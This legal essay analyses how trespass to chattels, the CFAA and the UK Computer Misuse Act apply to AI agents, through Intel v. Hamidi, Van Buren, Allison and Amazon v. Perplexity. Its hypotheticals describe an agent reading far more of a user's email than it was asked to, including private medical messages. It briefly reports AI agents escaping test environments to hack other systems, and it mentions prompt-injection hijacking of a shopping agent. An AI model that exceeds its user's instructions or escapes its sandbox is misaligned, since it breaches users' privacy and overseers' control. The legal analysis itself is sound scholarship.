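Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, ran a group that criticized the company's treatment of its staff. Over 21 months he sent six emails to Intel employees, each to thousands of work addresses, and by the group's account to as many as 35,000. He had taken the addresses from an Intel directory that someone sent him anonymously on a floppy disk. He did not breach Intel's security, and he removed anyone who asked from the list. In March 1998 Intel told him in writing to stop, but he sent another mailing that September. He used different computers to evade Intel's filters.

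Much like Cyber Promotions, Hamidi had been told to stop sending messages and had evaded attempts to block them. The trial court ordered him to stop, and the appeals court agreed. The California Supreme Court reversed in 2003, by four votes to three according to Holland & Knight's *Intel Corporation v. Hamidi* (2003).

Justice Werdegar, writing for the majority, held that an electronic message is not a trespass to chattels in California unless it damages the receiving computer or impairs how that computer works. Intel had no evidence that the messages had slowed its system or added to the cost of running it. The messages had briefly used some storage and processing, but losing the use of a chattel counts as harm only if it lasts long enough for someone to estimate the loss.

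Intel's real complaint was that employees spent time reading and discussing the messages. The Supreme Court of California answered that this did not injure Intel's computers, just as an upsetting letter does not injure the mailbox. Intel had no property interest in its employees' time. It also could not count as harm the hours its technicians had spent trying to block Hamidi, because then anyone could create the harm needed for a lawsuit by trying to prevent harm. Intel had given up its claim for money and wanted only an order against future mailings, but it still had to show that some injury was likely.

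The majority explained *CompuServe* and *eBay* as cases where the defendant had interfered with the working of the computers or threatened to, and did not say that either had reached the wrong result. It read Whyte's remark about using another's property together with the finding about imitators, and said that the remark alone would misstate the law. The magistrate judge in the Oyster case had therefore misread *eBay*. The majority was more doubtful about Graham's use of lost goodwill, noting that the part of the Restatement he relied on was meant for bodily injury and for damage to other goods or land. It did not have to decide the point, because CompuServe's customers had at least been complaining about how the email service worked.

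In dissent, Justice Brown imagined an election candidate painting a slogan in washable paint on the bumpers of a rival's cars. On the majority's reasoning, Brown thought, the rival could not get a court order unless the paint increased the cars' fuel consumption or lowered their resale value. Brown would have let Hamidi write to the staff at first, but not after Intel objected. As the example shows, the harm requirement may leave an owner who has said no with no remedy except a better filter. The majority accepted that result partly because the case was about speech. It worried that a company could otherwise use trespass law to stop any message whose contents it disliked. An AI agent that opens the wrong emails does not raise that worry, so a later court might have less reason to require harm, though the majority did not limit its statement of the rule to speech.

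### Five hundred messages instead of five

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to read the last five emails from a landlord and summarize them. The agent reads 500 emails from many people, going back several years. It doesn't delete or forward any of them, and it puts no noticeable extra load on the email service.

The email service is the natural plaintiff in trespass, because it possesses the servers. If the service allows AI agents, it has no complaint under any of the three decisions. Its terms let the account holder open all 500 messages, and the limit of five came only from the user's instruction to the agent.

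The result could change if the service had told the AI company to stay off its servers. Under *CompuServe*, the agent would then be using them without permission. But Graham also looked for a loss, and 500 ordinary requests would not fill a disk or drive away other customers. The user might close the email account in anger, a small loss of goodwill for the service, but would more likely be angry at the AI company.

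The service would have a better chance under *eBay*. Whyte accepted that even a small use of capacity was an injury, and the service could argue that other agents would do the same. If a million users had agents that each read 500 messages instead of five, it would have to deliver 500 million messages instead of five million. But an order based on this reasoning would also stop an agent that read exactly five messages, as the user had asked. The agent's fault would be ignoring the service's ban, and disobeying the user would matter only because it added traffic.

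The service could not show a measurable loss, so its claim would fail under *Intel* unless it could show a threatened one, with evidence that the load would become serious as more people used such agents.

The user would have a weaker trespass claim than the service. A note to California's standard jury instructions, reproduced in Justia's *CACI No. 2101. Trespass to Chattels*, quotes an 1875 decision under which a person who neither possesses goods nor has a right to possess them cannot sue for trespass to them. The user therefore cannot sue over the email servers, and the user's own laptop is unharmed, as in the coffee-machine example.

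The California Court of Appeal rejected a stronger version of the same complaint in *Casillas v. Berkshire Hathaway Homestate Insurance Company* (2022). Two people who had brought injury claims alleged that investigators working for insurance companies had broken into a computer system used by their lawyers. The investigators allegedly did this almost every day for 15 months and copied about 33,000 litigation files, which held medical and financial details and letters to lawyers. The plaintiffs conceded that the copying had not damaged the system or the files or kept anyone from using them, but argued that they had lost their privacy. The court held that this was not an injury to property, even if they owned the files. If secretly copying thousands of confidential files is not a trespass to chattels in California, neither is an agent's reading 495 emails too many.

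The California Court of Appeal pointed out that the plaintiffs might have had a claim under the state's computer-access statute or for invasion of privacy, though they had dropped the privacy claim. A user could try the same claims. But privacy is a different interest from having one's instructions followed. If the other 495 emails had been newsletters, the agent would have disobeyed the user just as much while revealing almost nothing.

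Under the harm requirement, an agent that stays within the user's instructions can give rise to a trespass claim while one that exceeds them does not. Suppose the agent reads only the five emails from the landlord, but a fault makes it request each one a million times, and the email service goes down for an afternoon. The agent has opened nothing that the user put off limits, but the service has a strong case for harm, though it must also show that the use was intentional and unauthorized. The agent that read 500 emails went far beyond its instructions, but nobody has a claim in trespass, because the law here protects the machine rather than the user's interest in being obeyed.

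English law might not require harm, but this problem would remain. In *Trespass on the Web*, a 2002 comment for SCL, a British society for computer lawyers, the barrister Helen Barnard wrote that leading textbooks treat any direct, unauthorized contact with another's goods as a trespass, even if it does no damage. She found little case law on the point and advised website owners to collect evidence of harm anyway. On the textbook view, an email service in England that had banned AI agents could sue over all 500 messages or over just five. Barnard expected the website owner's terms to define the permission, so the user's instruction would still not count.

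### Should a server be treated like land?

If courts gave servers the same protection as land, a platform could exclude any program without proving harm. Richard Epstein, a law professor who wrote a brief for several industry groups in *Intel*, urged the court to adopt this rule. He expected most companies to keep allowing email, searches and links because they profit from them. If a company refused, the two sides could negotiate a license.

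Other scholars doubted that negotiation would work on such a scale. Mark Lemley said that under Epstein's rule people would need permission from everyone they wrote to and from the owner of every server that carried the message. Dan Hunter asked whether someone sending a joke to a colleague at another university would first have to read that university's email policy. Lawrence Lessig argued that eBay gained from an open network, and that the network becomes less valuable as each site adds its own rules of exclusion. Another critic of *eBay* warned that website owners would use trespass law to restrict information about products and prices, which is the information needed by the user who wants three coffee machines compared.

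The majority in *Intel* said it would be rash to choose between these views while the dispute was unresolved, so it kept the ordinary rule for chattels and left any change to the legislature. It also noted that Intel might still have lost if its servers had been treated as land, because in California electromagnetic signals that cross someone's land are not a trespass unless they cause physical damage.

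Bellia's *Defending Cyberproperty* (2004) described the dispute as a choice between two kinds of legal protection. Under a property rule, the owner of a computer system decides who may use it and can get a court order against anyone else. Under a liability rule, others may use the system on terms set by a court or legislature. Most scholars preferred some form of liability rule. Dan Burk, for example, suggested borrowing from nuisance law, so that a court would weigh the harm of an unwanted use against its benefit.

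Bellia objected that the critics had overlooked technical barriers. An owner who cannot get help from a court will block visitors with software, without the exceptions and common sense that a judge can apply. Weak legal protection could therefore leave the internet more closed than strong protection would. She proposed a middle course, in which owners could exclude people who had actual notice of the rules or who encountered a system whose setup made the restriction plain. Terms posted on some distant page would not be enough. She would make a few exceptions, such as when an owner blocked access mainly to suppress competition.

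Under Bellia's test, CompuServe and eBay would both still win because they had given direct warnings. Intel would probably win too. The test fits AI agents fairly well, since an AI company can receive a letter and its software can read a notice. But the test protects the platform's wishes, so it would not help a user who asked for five messages unless the platform had adopted the user's instructions as its own limits.

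Her prediction about barriers has held up. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, describe an arms race in which platforms try to detect and block AI agents and developers find ways round each new defence. Weak trespass law may not have caused this race, because platforms could use contracts and computer-access statutes throughout. Pattison and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from Bellia's. They want a strong presumption that a user may send an authorized AI agent wherever the user may go, with platforms free to restrict it only to prevent concrete harm and only by the least restrictive means. The harm requirement would then limit when a platform can block an agent, rather than when it can sue. The *Intel* majority did not go that far, and assumed that a company may filter out any messages it likes.

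### Recent claims over AI crawlers

Most trespass claims that have followed the growth of AI concern crawlers that collect text, which resemble Bidder's Edge more than they resemble an assistant working in one user's account. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* describes the leading example. On June 4, 2025, Reddit, a network of online communities, sued Anthropic in a California state court, alleging that Anthropic had copied Reddit users' posts to train the AI model Claude. Reddit brought five claims, including trespass to chattels.

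Anthropic had the case moved to federal court, arguing that copyright law displaced Reddit's state-law claims. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) reports that the argument covered all five claims, including trespass, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit's AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025) does not list trespass among the claims covered. The federal judge, Trina Thompson, rejected the argument and sent the case back to state court on March 30, 2026. In a tentative ruling ten days earlier, quoted in MLex's *Reddit scraping suit against Anthropic belongs in state court* (2026), Thompson described the claims as arising partly from "technical trespass and server impairment" and found that none of them sought to enforce rights equivalent to copyright. Whyte had said much the same about eBay's trespass claim. Thompson decided only which court should hear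 the case, so Reddit has yet to prove that Anthropic's crawler impaired its servers, as *Intel* requires.

In November 2024, another trespass claim survived an early challenge. A federal court in California let X Corp., which owns the social network X, proceed with its claim against the data-collection company Bright Data, according to internetcases' *X can claim trespass to chattel in data scraping case*.

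Pattison and colleagues call trespass suits over automated access "rare and difficult" because the platform has to show harm or a reasonable expectation of it. Platforms can also bring claims that do not depend on the condition of their servers, such as breach of terms of service that forbid bots. When Reddit sued Perplexity and the data-collection company SerpApi, it relied mainly on a federal law against bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, and Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) lists no trespass claim in the complaint. Trespass would have fit poorly because the defendants had allegedly taken Reddit's posts from Google's search results, using Google's servers rather than Reddit's.

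Copyright claims over scraping can also fail. Most of Reddit's claims about bypassing locks survived the defendants' motion to dismiss, but when Google sued SerpApi on a similar theory, a California federal judge dismissed the complaint, at least for now. According to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*, Google had not plausibly alleged that its anti-scraping system operated with the copyright owners' authority. If such claims keep failing, trespass may look more attractive to platforms.

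Harm may also have become easier to prove against crawlers. In a June 2026 article on Techdirt, Tori Noble defended automated access to public websites but accepted that AI bots can slow some sites or take them offline. The owner of a site that a crawler has taken offline has the kind of evidence that eBay lacked.

One user's AI agent rarely produces such evidence, and the Ninth Circuit left the tort question open in Amazon's suit against Perplexity. A platform could still argue from cumulative load, perhaps more strongly than eBay could. Whyte had to imagine 30 or 40 companies copying Bidder's Edge, but a single AI company may run agents for millions of users. A court that treated those agents' requests as the company's own could add them up without guessing what anyone else would do. But the platform would need to show that the agents had increased its load, and an agent that checks three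 coffee machines may only replace three page views the user would have made by hand.

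## Van Buren and Allison: permitted access used in a forbidden way

Trespass to chattels protects the machine, so it does little for a user whose AI agent has read too much email. Statutes in the United States and the United Kingdom go further and can make unauthorized access to a computer a crime even if the computer suffers no harm. Both statutes clearly cover a stranger who guesses a password. They are harder to apply to someone who had permission to use a computer but used it in a way its owner had forbidden. The highest court in each country has decided such a case, and the two decisions could lead to different results for an AI agent that exceeds its instructions.

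### A license-plate search for money

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked a local man, Andrew Albo, for a loan. Albo secretly recorded the request and complained to the sheriff's office. The FBI then arranged for Albo to offer Van Buren around $5,000 to look up a license plate in a police database, supposedly to find out whether a woman Albo had met at a strip club was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his own valid login, knowing that his department barred personal use of the database. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The vote was six to three, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*.

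The CFAA makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. It defines exceeding authorized access as using permitted access to get or change information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". Both sides agreed that Van Buren could log in and retrieve license-plate records, but they disagreed about the word "so". The government took it to cover the circumstances in which he obtained the record, including his purpose. Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, replied that "so" refers back to something already stated, and the only way of obtaining information that the definition had stated was using a computer one is authorized to access.

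The opinion illustrates this with two folders. An employee who may take files from Folder Y does not violate the CFAA by taking them to help with a job application to a competitor. An employee who takes files from Folder X without having access to it does violate the CFAA, even if human resources would have provided paper copies. Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that the question is whether a person can enter a computer system and the particular area of it. If so, the person's reason for entering is irrelevant.

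The statute's history supported this reading. The 1984 version had covered people who used permitted access "for purposes to which such authorization does not extend", and Congress later removed those words. Barrett also pointed to the part of the CFAA that lets victims sue, which defines damage and loss in terms of harm to data and computer systems, such as corrupted files. Van Buren's search had caused no such harm. The majority in *Intel* had similarly looked for harm to the computer.

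Justice Thomas, in dissent, relied on the trespass rule that someone allowed onto land for one purpose has no right to enter it for another. He gave the example of a valet, who may take a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride. Barrett did not dispute the rule. She accepted that Thomas's reading of "entitled" worked in the abstract, and that in ordinary speech Van Buren might well have exceeded his authorized access. But Congress had written its own definition, and the Court had to follow it. The decision therefore shows only that one statute omits the rule on exceeding consent, not that the rule makes no sense for computers.

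### Can a written rule close a gate?

In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether limits in contracts and policies count too. The security expert Bruce Schneier found this baffling. He wrote in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA* (2021) that the Court had overturned the conviction because only a policy, not technology, had limited what Van Buren could do.

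The footnote makes more sense if a limit on purpose is different from a limit on area. Van Buren's department let him see every license-plate record and restricted only his reasons for looking. A policy barring sales staff from the personnel folder would put it off limits to them for every purpose, even if it had no lock. A court could treat such a policy as a closed gate without contradicting *Van Buren*. Physical trespass law already works this way. In *Norms of Computer Trespass*, Kerr cites an Ohio case in which a man trespassed by walking into a part of a store marked "Employees Only".

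Kerr would not extend that rule to websites. He argued that access to a website should be unauthorized only when someone bypasses an authentication requirement, such as a password, that checks whether the person has the right to enter. He regarded hidden web addresses and blocks on particular IP addresses as "speed bumps" that a person may get around without committing a crime. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* acknowledges that the Court did not settle whether a warning letter or terms of service can close a gate, but expects courts to read the gate metaphor narrowly.

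For a user, the footnote may matter more than the main holding. The instruction "Read the invoices so that you can do my tax return" limits an AI agent's purpose, and after *Van Buren* that limit almost certainly has no force under the CFAA. A limit on which areas the agent may enter, such as "Never open the folder called Medical", might have force.

### The accounts she had not been assigned

The British case, described in SCL's *RE Allison; v Bow Street Magistrates’ Court, Ex Parte Allison* (1999), involved O, a credit analyst at an American Express office in Plantation, Florida. Her job was to work on the accounts of certain customers who owed the company money, but the computer also let her open accounts she had not been assigned. She opened some of these and passed the information to others, who used it to forge credit cards and obtain large sums. The United States wanted to extradite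 a man named Allison, who had allegedly conspired with her, and the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, had to decide whether her access was unauthorized under English law.

Under section 17(5) of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person's access to a program or data is unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control access "of the kind in question" to it and does not have consent to that kind of access from someone who is. Lower courts had taken this to mean that someone allowed to see one customer's account had authority to see other data of the same kind. The Lords disagreed because "kind" describes the access, not the data. Reading a file, copying it and erasing it are different kinds of access, and consent to one need not include the others. The consent must also cover the specific data the person opens. The Lords added that controlling access means being entitled to authorize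 it, so the analyst's ability to bring up an account on her screen did not give her authority to look at it.

The lower courts had been following *DPP v Bignell*, a 1997 decision on facts very like Van Buren's. Two Metropolitan Police officers had operators look up the registration and ownership of cars on the Police National Computer for private reasons. According to the law report in The Independent, the Divisional Court held that officers who used the database at an authorized level but for an unauthorized purpose did not commit the offence. The US Supreme Court gave essentially the same answer 24 years later.

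In *Allison* the Lords thought the Bignells had probably been rightly acquitted, but for a narrower reason. The operator had authority to answer requests that police officers made in the proper form, and had done only that. An officer who ran the search personally, as Van Buren did, could not rely on this reason. Someone who lied to a company's AI agent to get a customer's record might not be able to rely on it either, because no authorized human would have handled the request. But the analyst in *Allison* had no permission to open the accounts at issue, so the case did not settle whether a forbidden purpose alone makes access to permitted data unauthorized in English law.

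### One inbox under both laws

Suppose a user gives an AI agent access to an email account and asks it to add up this year's invoices. One login opens every message. The agent reads the invoices, then reads several messages from a clinic about the user's test results.

The agent had access to the whole inbox. Only the user's instruction separated the clinic's messages from the invoices, and that instruction resembles the police department's policy in *Van Buren*. The agent therefore probably did not exceed authorized access under the CFAA. This assumes that the AI company is the one accessing the account, which is a separate question and the central one in Amazon's suit against Perplexity.

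Under the Computer Misuse Act, the user is probably entitled to decide who may read the messages, and consented only to the agent reading invoices. After *Allison*, permission to read some messages does not extend to others just because they are also emails, so the access was probably unauthorized. But section 1 also requires a person who intended to secure access and knew that it was unauthorized, and the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* confirms that recklessness is not enough. If the agent simply made a mistake, there may be no such person, because the user did not want the messages read and nobody at the AI company may have known about them.

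Neither law would then make anyone a criminal, in the United States because the access was permitted and in England because nobody had the necessary knowledge. The two laws could lead to different results if the facts were different.

| Change in the facts | CFAA after *Van Buren* | Computer Misuse Act after *Allison* |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company designed the agent to read whole inboxes for the company's own use | Probably no violation, since the login opened every message | Possibly an offence, if someone at the company knew that users had consented only to invoices |
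| The user had written "never open the folder called Medical" | Undecided, because of the footnote | Access unauthorized, with better evidence of the limit, but someone must still have known |
| The login covered only an invoices folder, and the agent found a saved password that opened the rest | Probably a closed gate, though the access must be intentional | Access unauthorized, with the same need for knowledge |
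| The agent erased the invoices after reading them | Does not exceed authorized access if the login allowed deletion | Access probably unauthorized, since consent to read is not consent to erase |

The clearest difference is in the first row. A prosecutor in England would not have to prove that the company knew about the clinic, because under section 1(2) the intent need not be directed at any particular data. It would be enough that the company's engineers knew the agent would open messages its users had not agreed to share. In the United States, the engineers could answer that the users had handed over the login.

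A court would also have to decide what the instruction covered. A hospital bill is both an invoice and a medical message, so an agent that opened one would have followed the instruction. An agent may also have to open a message to find out whether it contains an invoice. According to the CPS, the Lords accepted that an employee is guilty only if the employer clearly defined the limits of the employee's authority. By that standard, a user who had said only "read the invoices" might lose a case over the first message the agent opened from the clinic, but probably not one over the tenth.

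### Permitted data, prohibited method

Owners also try to limit how people obtain data they are allowed to have. Oracle let its software customers download support materials. Rimini Street, another company that supported those customers, downloaded the materials for them with automated tools, which Oracle's terms of use prohibited. In *Oracle USA, Inc. v. Rimini Street, Inc.* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that this did not violate California's computer-crime statute, which resembles the CFAA. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, explains that the result depended on whether Rimini had authority to take and use the materials. Rimini had that authority through the customers, and did not lose it by using a forbidden method.

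This is almost the reverse of *eBay*, where Whyte thought that software exceeded a permission to search by searching repeatedly. Both decisions can stand because the *eBay* court applied a rule of property and the *Rimini* court applied a statute with criminal penalties. *Rimini* helps an AI company whose agent looks up prices that the user may see on a site that bans bots. It does not help with the clinic's messages, because the user had not agreed to let the agent read them by any method.

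Wu draws on *Rimini* and *Van Buren* to propose a broader rule, under which an AI company whose agent is carrying out a user's task is presumed to share the user's authorization unless the company uses the session for its own ends. The exception is hard to reconcile with *Van Buren*, since Van Buren used his login entirely for his own ends and won. Wu could reply that Van Buren had his own account, while an AI company has only the authority the user lent it. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes the purpose of the access matter again under the statute. Like Kerr's agency test, Wu's rule also leaves out the simplest version of the inbox case, in which an agent reads the clinic's messages by mistake and serves neither the user nor the company.

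### Instructions with no barrier behind them

Two principles favor reading criminal statutes narrowly. Fair notice requires that people be able to tell in advance what is a crime, and the rule of lenity requires courts to resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Barrett thought the CFAA clear enough to decide the case without lenity, but warned that the government's reading would criminalize "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". Reading the news on a work computer could be a crime, and so could using a false name on Facebook. Guilt could also depend on how an employer worded its rules, because the government conceded that the CFAA does not cover misuse of information after someone has properly obtained it. The same search could be a crime in a police department that forbade using a database for private purposes, but not in one that forbade only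 using information from it for private purposes.

These arguments are even stronger for instructions to AI agents. A workplace policy is written down for all staff to read, but a user may tell an agent to "go through my bills and see where I can save" and then change the task twice in the same conversation. It would be harsh to make a prison term depend on what that instruction covered.

The narrow reading disadvantages the user. If only technical barriers count as gates, the instruction "just the invoices" has no effect under the CFAA unless someone turns it into a restriction that the email service's computers enforce. Users can rarely do this themselves, because they can choose only among the restrictions that the platform or the AI company offers. These restrictions are also less precise than words. Software can lock a folder, but it can't easily lock every medical message mixed in with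 the invoices, and no lock can ensure that an agent reads an invoice only for the user's tax return.

English law gives spoken limits more weight. The CPS tells prosecutors to look beyond the employment contract to oral advice and office practices when deciding what an employee was allowed to do. Nobody is guilty without knowing that the access was unauthorized, which provides some fair notice. Barrett had considered a similar safeguard, a requirement of intent, and found it inadequate because it does not protect employees who know the rule against personal use and check the sports scores anyway. English law mostly relies on prosecutors not to charge such people, and not everyone trusts them to hold back. In CyberUp Campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’*, a spokesperson for the group, which campaigns to reform the Act, complained that revised CPS guidance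 was still too broad. Barrett was just as wary of American prosecutors, whose own policy said only that charges for breaking a website's terms "may not be warranted".

Barrett seems to have the stronger argument for criminal law. But that argument is about punishment, and the CFAA uses the same definition in private lawsuits. A user who wanted only to recover the cost of an agent's mistake would therefore face a rule designed to keep people out of prison, and would also have to prove damage or loss of the technological kind that Barrett described. A legislature could define the crime and the civil claim separately, as ordinary trespass law already does to some extent, keeping the crime narrow while letting users sue over limits they had stated clearly.

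### Enforcement in 2026

Neither country's government has settled how these statutes apply to an AI agent that exceeds its user's instructions, though both have paid more attention to AI agents in 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that in a June executive order, the president directed the US Justice Department to prioritize prosecuting people who hack with AI, for example by having AI agents break into data for a criminal purpose. The order changes prosecutors' priorities, but it cannot change what the CFAA prohibits, so they still have to satisfy the gates test.

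After AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, as Edward Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The bill addresses who is liable for a hack, not whether an agent commits one by reading the wrong messages in an inbox it has permission to open. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) found lawmakers and legal experts debating whether to use the CFAA, consumer-protection rules or a new federal law against AI companies. In December, in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026), Johnson described House Democrats as wanting new rules, while Republicans complained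 that the government was not enforcing existing laws.

The British government has concentrated on larger incidents. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 12, 2026), it promised to explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would protect services such as hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight. It was also working out how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents. As of September 2026, the official online copy of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* was last modified in February 2023, so an English court hearing the inbox case would most likely start from section 17 as the Lords read it in 1999.

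## Amazon v. Perplexity: the user consents and the platform refuses

A user may approve of everything an AI agent does on a shopping account while the shop wants to keep the agent out. The leading case is Amazon's suit against Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser can shop for its users. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, sided with Perplexity because the court thought the user, not the company, had accessed Amazon's computers. Ten years earlier the same court had sided with the platform in a similar dispute.

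### Power Ventures and the second permission

Power Ventures ran a website where people could see their contacts from several social networks in one place. In December 2008 it offered $100 to each of the first 100 people who brought in 100 new friends. Users who took part let Power use their Facebook accounts to publicize the offer. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked the address its requests came from, but Power continued from other addresses.

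In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit accepted that users' consent was arguably enough to let Power access Facebook until Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarizes the rule as allowing a platform to revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their credentials, and says that continued access after such a letter violates the CFAA. The court compared Power to someone borrowing jewelry from a friend's safe-deposit box. The friend can lend the key, but the bank controls entry to the building and can turn away a borrower who arrives with a shotgun. Power likewise needed permission from both the users, who controlled their data, and Facebook, which controlled the servers.

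The shotgun makes the bank's refusal look sensible, but the rule did not require Facebook to have a good reason. Facebook only had to tell Power clearly and directly that it refused access. Power's breach of Facebook's posted terms would not have been enough. Graham had made much the same distinction in *CompuServe*.

Facebook also proved harm more easily than it would have in trespass. Its staff had spent more than $5,000 worth of time investigating and responding to Power, and the court counted this toward the loss that a private claim under the CFAA requires. The court in *Intel*, by contrast, did not count the hours technicians spent trying to block Hamidi. A platform that wants to keep out an AI agent therefore has good reason to sue under the CFAA.

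### How Comet shops

Perplexity's browser, Comet, works much like Google Chrome and runs on the user's computer. The main difference, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), is an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can carry out tasks on websites at the user's direction.

Suppose a user asks the Assistant to compare three coffee machines on Amazon. Perplexity's servers may receive screenshots of the user's browser and send back instructions for the next step. The browser then opens a page or clicks a button, and the request goes to Amazon from the user's computer through the user's signed-in session. Amazon sends the page back to the same computer, and this repeats until the task is done.

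Amazon and Perplexity disagreed about which part of this cycle matters. Perplexity pointed out that the Assistant cannot work wholly independently, since it relies on the user's direction as well as instructions from Perplexity's servers. According to MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025), Amazon replied that the agent exists on Perplexity's system and sends and receives the traffic, even if that traffic passes through the user's computer.

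Amazon also wanted the browser's user-agent string, the short line of text that normally identifies a browser to each website, to show when a customer had switched on the Assistant. Perplexity chose not to include this label, so the Assistant's requests looked like those of a person using an ordinary browser. Amazon had said openly that the label would let it block the Assistant, so Perplexity had little reason to cooperate.

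### Warnings, a lawsuit and an injunction

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* recounts what happened next, according to Amazon's complaint. When Amazon objected to Comet, a Perplexity executive named Shevelenko replied that Comet was not "agentic", though Perplexity was advertising it as agentic. On August 19, 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it. Amazon complained twice in September to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas.

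Amazon (2025) then sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter on October 31. Amazon objected that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect customers' passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for data security. It also cited reports that attackers could hijack the Assistant through prompt injection, in one case with a single click. It argued that by hiding the agent, Perplexity was interfering with Amazon's efforts to manage these risks.

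In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the CFAA and its California counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). The complaint used the language of property law, arguing that a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). But the claims were statutory, so Amazon did not have to prove the harm that trespass law requires. Perplexity had already responded in a blog post that Amazon was "bullying" a smaller company and threatening users' freedom to choose an AI assistant.

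Federal trial judge Maxine Chesney ruled for Amazon on March 9, 2026, finding that it was likely to win under both statutes and would suffer harm that money could not repair. The preliminary injunction barred Perplexity from using Comet's agent to make purchases on Amazon while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). The order was due to take effect on March 17. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit put it on hold on or just before that day, so Comet's users could keep shopping during the appeal.

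### The Ninth Circuit's answer

On August 4, 2026, a panel of three judges vacated the injunction. The main reason, Smith (2026) wrote in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, was that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. A company that has not accessed a computer does not need the owner's authorization, so the panel did not have to decide whether Amazon's letter had revoked any authorization.

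The panel used the Supreme Court's definition of access from *Van Buren*, which is entering a computer system or a part of one. It noted that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the Assistant is neither. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes Smith's conclusion that, however advanced it is, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user therefore entered Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity might receive screenshots and send instructions, but that did not amount to entering Amazon's servers.

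The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* as a decision mostly about authorization rather than access. Power had contacted Facebook from its own computers, so there was little reason to dispute who was accessing Facebook. The panel also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 case about a browser extension that collected only data Meta had already sent to the user. The panel acknowledged that the Assistant does more than passively collect data, but still did not regard Perplexity as the one accessing Amazon's computers.

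It also found support in the rule of lenity. Liability would have stretched an anti-hacking law a long way and might have made criminals of ordinary customers for helping Perplexity get unauthorized access.

The remaining requirements for an injunction also favored Perplexity. Amazon argued that the Assistant gave customers a worse shopping experience, which could damage their goodwill toward Amazon. The panel found this too abstract, because customers who had chosen to use the Assistant would blame the Assistant. CompuServe's subscribers, by contrast, had not chosen to receive junk email. Amazon's evidence of security risks was limited, and the panel thought an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

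### Is the user really the one who enters?

If the Assistant is a tool, a court still has to ask who was using it, as it would with a burglar's crowbar. Both the user and Perplexity had some control. The user chose the shop and the task, while Perplexity's servers could determine which page to open next and which button to press.

In Perplexity's favor, software companies routinely make choices like this, and no one thinks they are entering the websites their customers visit. A navigation app may direct a driver down a private road, but the driver is the one who trespasses. If sending an instruction to a user's browser counted as access, the makers of spam filters, translation tools and screen readers might also need permission from every website. The comparison to a navigation app is imperfect because the Assistant also carries out the instructions, and the user may not be watching.

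The panel's treatment of the California statute is less convincing. The CDAFA covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes it "to be accessed". Instructions that make a browser open a page on Amazon seem to cause access, even if the browser belongs to someone else. The panel answered that the question is still who accessed the computer or caused the access, and that this was the user. But two people can cause the same event, as trespass to land has long recognized. § 158 covers a defendant who causes a thing or a third person to enter, so someone who flies a drone through a neighbor's window is liable even if they stay on the street.

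Treating the user as the one who enters protects users who want an agent that the platform has refused, but it doesn't help users whose own agent goes too far. If the agent in the inbox example worked through a browser like Comet, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests that the user accessed the clinic's messages and the AI company did not. A CFAA claim by the user against the company would then fail before a court considered what the user's instruction allowed.

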